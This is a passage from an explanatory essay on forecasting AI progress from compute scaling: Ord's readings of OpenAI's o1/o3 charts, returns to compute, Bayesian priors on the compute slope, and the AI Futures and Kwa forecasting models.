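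That compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the borrowed curve. A 12-point improvement is equivalent to using ten times the compute if the curve rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, but 32 times if it rises by only 8.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures AI progress in standard deviations of human ability, and its sources of evidence give different estimates. Results for GPT-4 suggest about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, with large error bars, and contest results for OpenAI's reasoning models fit that figure. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six. If a model at the level of the median person got 100 times the compute, it would reach the level of one person in 44 at one standard deviation per tenfold increase, or one in about 30,000 at two. Anyone who uses the higher estimate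 has to assume that artificial networks gain from compute much as brains gain from size.

For decades, forecasters have used the brain to estimate AI progress, but usually to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, not how much capability improves as compute grows. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers' operations per second with the brain's and in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain, and gave a median date of 2050.

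### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. According to the caption, performance "smoothly improves" with both. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

Readers could see that compute helped and that the points lay close to a straight line. To calculate the slope per tenfold increase in compute, they also needed to know how much compute the axis covered. A rise of 33 points is a slope of 33 if the axis covers one tenfold increase, and about 8 if it covers four.

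Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), worked out that each axis covers almost exactly two tenfold increases. (Tick marks on a log axis can show this without numbers, because their uneven spacing repeats with every tenfold.) OpenAI later published a version with the relative amounts of compute marked, which confirmed it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also read a chart from the launch of o3, the next model in the series:

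| Chart | Rise in accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100× | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 33% to 66% | 100× | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 26% to 88% | 10,000× | 15.5 |

Ord concludes from these readings that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded up. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 16.5 percentage points, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute. If it adds 15.5 points, it takes about 7,400 times.

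Reading points by eye adds uncertainty. If each end of the line from 33% to 66% has a standard error of 3 points, moving the slope by one standard error either way gives estimates from 1,700 to 15,000 times. The last row of the table helps by covering a wider range of compute, but it combines results from two models. Any improvement in data or methods between o1 and o3 would make reinforcement learning compute look more effective than it was.

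Ord checked the rule against token use. If ten times the reinforcement learning compute is worth about three times the inference compute, o3 should match o1 with a third of the tokens, and it roughly does. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens, but this is weak support because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute, so the tenfold increase that would fit the rule is only inferred.

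Comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining also required a slope taken from other studies. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives his "educated guess" that such a step would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. If inference and training compute were worth the same, the step would take 10,000 times as much.

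The straight lines also don't show why o1 improved. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer gives a similar line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but the charts offer little evidence either way.

### A dependable law with poor returns

Even when a scaling law is entirely reliable and its slope is known precisely, the returns can be bad, and people can disagree about whether compute is worth buying. Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the scaling laws behind the AI boom describe very poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

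How poor the returns to compute look depends on which outcome is measured. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, not a million times. Neither figure measures how much a lower loss is worth to a buyer.

Ben West raised a related objection in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). OpenAI had published graphs showing that its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year, and West asked whether the value of AI might be growing exponentially along with its cost. Ord doubted that compute was causing the revenue. Higher revenue also pays for more compute, and Ord did not believe that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue.

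A rough calculation suggests that the returns to compute could still be much better when measured in revenue than in loss. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the common Llama slope of 10.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, ten times the compute would correspond to 4.8 times the revenue. This probably overstates the effect of compute, because revenue also grew as companies devoted more chips to serving customers and as more people started using AI.

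Returns to compute may also come in jumps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. An average slope across many ordinary tasks would not show such a jump.

In the same discussion, Ord predicted that the boost from scaling, which has driven much of AI progress since 2020, will roughly halve. West asked whether it would halve again with each generation. Ord replied that the path was hard to describe in detail, and that scaling might become "maybe half as big a deal". This estimate is a judgment without a range, so it is hard to test. Ord did give a rough timetable of a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a mid-2026 growth rate of 15 index points a year, which shows no slowdown so far.

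### What a prior adds to a detected effect

A forecaster can also express the judgement as a probability distribution. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, has a parameter for how quickly trained judges can tell a model's text from real text. Epoch AI had no reliable data on this, so it polled its staff and used a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1. The middle 70% of the distribution runs from 9.84 to 290, a factor of 29.

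In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa sets a prior directly on a compute slope. He assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the log of effective compute. Under his prior, going from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times the effective compute, which near 50% is a slope of 14 to 38 percentage points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Kwa describes the model's parameter ranges as basically educated guesses, and this parameter is one of the two that most affect the forecast date.

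Forecasters often have to rely on such guesses when they work from company statements. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. To estimate a slope from that, a forecaster needs to know how far above trend the model was, how much extra compute it had, and how much of the excess came from compute. Suppose a model scores 4 points above trend with twice the expected compute. The slope is 13 points per tenfold increase in compute if compute accounts for all 4 points, but only 6.6 if it accounts for half.

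An invented example shows what an estimate adds. A forecaster's prior for the slope is a normal distribution with a mean of m = 3 points per tenfold and a standard deviation of s = 3. On learning only that the effect is positive, the forecaster removes the part of the distribution below zero, and the mean becomes

m + s·φ(m/s)/Φ(m/s) = 3.9,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. With an estimate y and its standard error e, the forecaster can instead average the prior and the estimate, weighted by their precision:

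(m/s² + y/e²)/(1/s² + 1/e²).

The last two rows below use studies A and B from the first section, which had the same p-value.

| What the forecaster learns | Mean slope | 95% range | Mean gain from 100× compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.0 | −2.9 to 8.9 | 6.0 | −5.8 to 17.8 |
| The effect is positive | 3.9 | 0.3 to 9.1 | 7.7 | 0.5 to 18.2 |
| Study B: 8, standard error 3.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 to 9.6 | 10.8 | 2.4 to 19.3 |
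| Study A: 0.5, standard error 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.8 |

Learning only that added compute helps rules out harm but doesn't lower the top of the range. Study A's estimate cuts the projected gain to 1 point. Study B's raises it to 10.8 points, still well below the 16 points that estimate alone implies. If the prior is sound, the reduction from 16 to 10.8 also guards against the exaggeration common in statistically significant estimates.

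A vague prior is a poor safeguard when only the sign of the effect is known. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 3, learning that the effect is positive would raise the mean slope from 3 to 9.2, which is higher than study B's estimate. The forecaster would be more optimistic only because they started out less certain.

The example assumes normal distributions, a known standard error and the same slope over both tenfold increases, and it leaves out the scatter of individual models. It also takes as certain that the true slope is positive. A report that a study found a significant positive effect is different evidence, because larger slopes are more likely to reach significance. If the forecaster had such a report and knew that the study's standard error was 3.1, the mean would rise to 5.7. With a standard error of 0.19, it would rise only to 4.0.

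### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, combines a time trend with many stated priors. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Compute enters the model in three places:

- Training compute feeds into effective compute, the model's main measure of AI ability.
- Experiment compute combines with coding labour to determine how fast researchers can test ideas.
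- A further share of compute runs the AI coders.

The forecasters divided the trend in METR's time horizons over calendar time by their estimate of how fast effective compute grew over the same period. This gives a slope of time horizon against effective compute, but it is not a direct measurement of how much ability each tenfold increase in training compute adds.

The 2026 version of the model does the same with the capability index. It matches growth of 15 index points a year to the current growth rate of effective compute, so the number of points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by three each year, a tenfold increase adds 12.8 points. If better methods multiply it by 20, a tenfold increase adds 7.5 points, yet both pairs of numbers reproduce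 the same past trend.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, only some parameter values rest on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The main inputs include:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | Judgement informed by METR's trend |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling is easier than the last | Judgement |
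| How fast AI improves at choosing research directions | Past speed of AI progress through the human range on various measures |
| Future compute and staff | Projections |

Inputs set by judgment can affect a forecast more than measured ones. METR reports that the parameter for whether doublings get easier could by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because of METR's revised task suite. The shorter estimates, together with results from new models, helped move one forecaster's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

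Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizons. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The two models broadly agree, which Kwa takes as a sign that the conclusions still hold in a simpler model. The agreement is not independent evidence about the effect of compute, because the models share much of their structure and Kwa took many of the parameter ranges from other forecasting models.

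### When a time trend is enough

There is a good case for leaving the compute slope out altogether. As in the section on the capability index, the yearly trend r combines the compute slope s, compute growth of g tenfolds a year and a yearly gain of a points from better methods:

r = s·g + a.

If g and a stay the same, capability rises by r points next year whatever the value of s. A forecaster can measure r directly instead of measuring the effects of compute and algorithms separately, which is much harder. For example, METR's estimate of the doubling time is far more precise than Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of yearly algorithmic progress.

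METR's extrapolation of time horizons works this way, and so does the final step of Merali's 20% productivity projection. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has a version that uses only three numbers, none of them a figure for compute: AI now doubles the speed of programmers at leading companies, the gain above normal speed doubles every 5 months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

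The starting speed-up is uncertain, though. The forecaster who chose these numbers treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, the milestone would be 44 months away if the speed-up starts at 1.04 and 13 months away if it starts at 4.

The argument fails when compute growth changes. The table below projects the capability index three years ahead, starting from its recent trend of 14 points a year and fivefold annual compute growth. The middle columns use the two ends of the interval for the common Llama slope and assume algorithms keep improving at their old rate. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

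| Training compute | Slope of 6.8 | Slope of 13.7 | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing fivefold a year | 42 points | 42 points | 42 points |
| Growth rate halves | 35 points | 28 points | 21 points |
| A policy freezes it at today's level | 28 points | 13 points | 0 points |

All three forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing at the old rate. Under a compute freeze, they range from no progress to two-thirds of the old pace. Judging a freeze requires the compute slope and an estimate of how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, neither of which can be found from the time trend alone.

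Moving compute from one use to another can mislead a forecaster even if the total stays the same. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its compute to a sixth, which Ord gives as a possible long-run share. Reinforcement learning compute rises about 17-fold, while compute for everything else falls only about 16%. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, the change would add 20 points on AIME. The developer can't repeat it, because a sixth of the total can grow at most sixfold. A trend line fitted to that period would still project gains at the same rate.

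Higher inference spending has the same effect on a trend. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the best score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 in about three months. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of o1's low-compute version, and that OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. If the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold cost difference would take about five years to disappear. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores alone would have mistaken much of the effect of that spending for three months of progress.

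The 2026 version of the AI Futures model treats compute more explicitly than earlier versions did. It simulates the leading company's training run directly, so the forecasters can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. Their published dates assume no such policy, because they describe what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.
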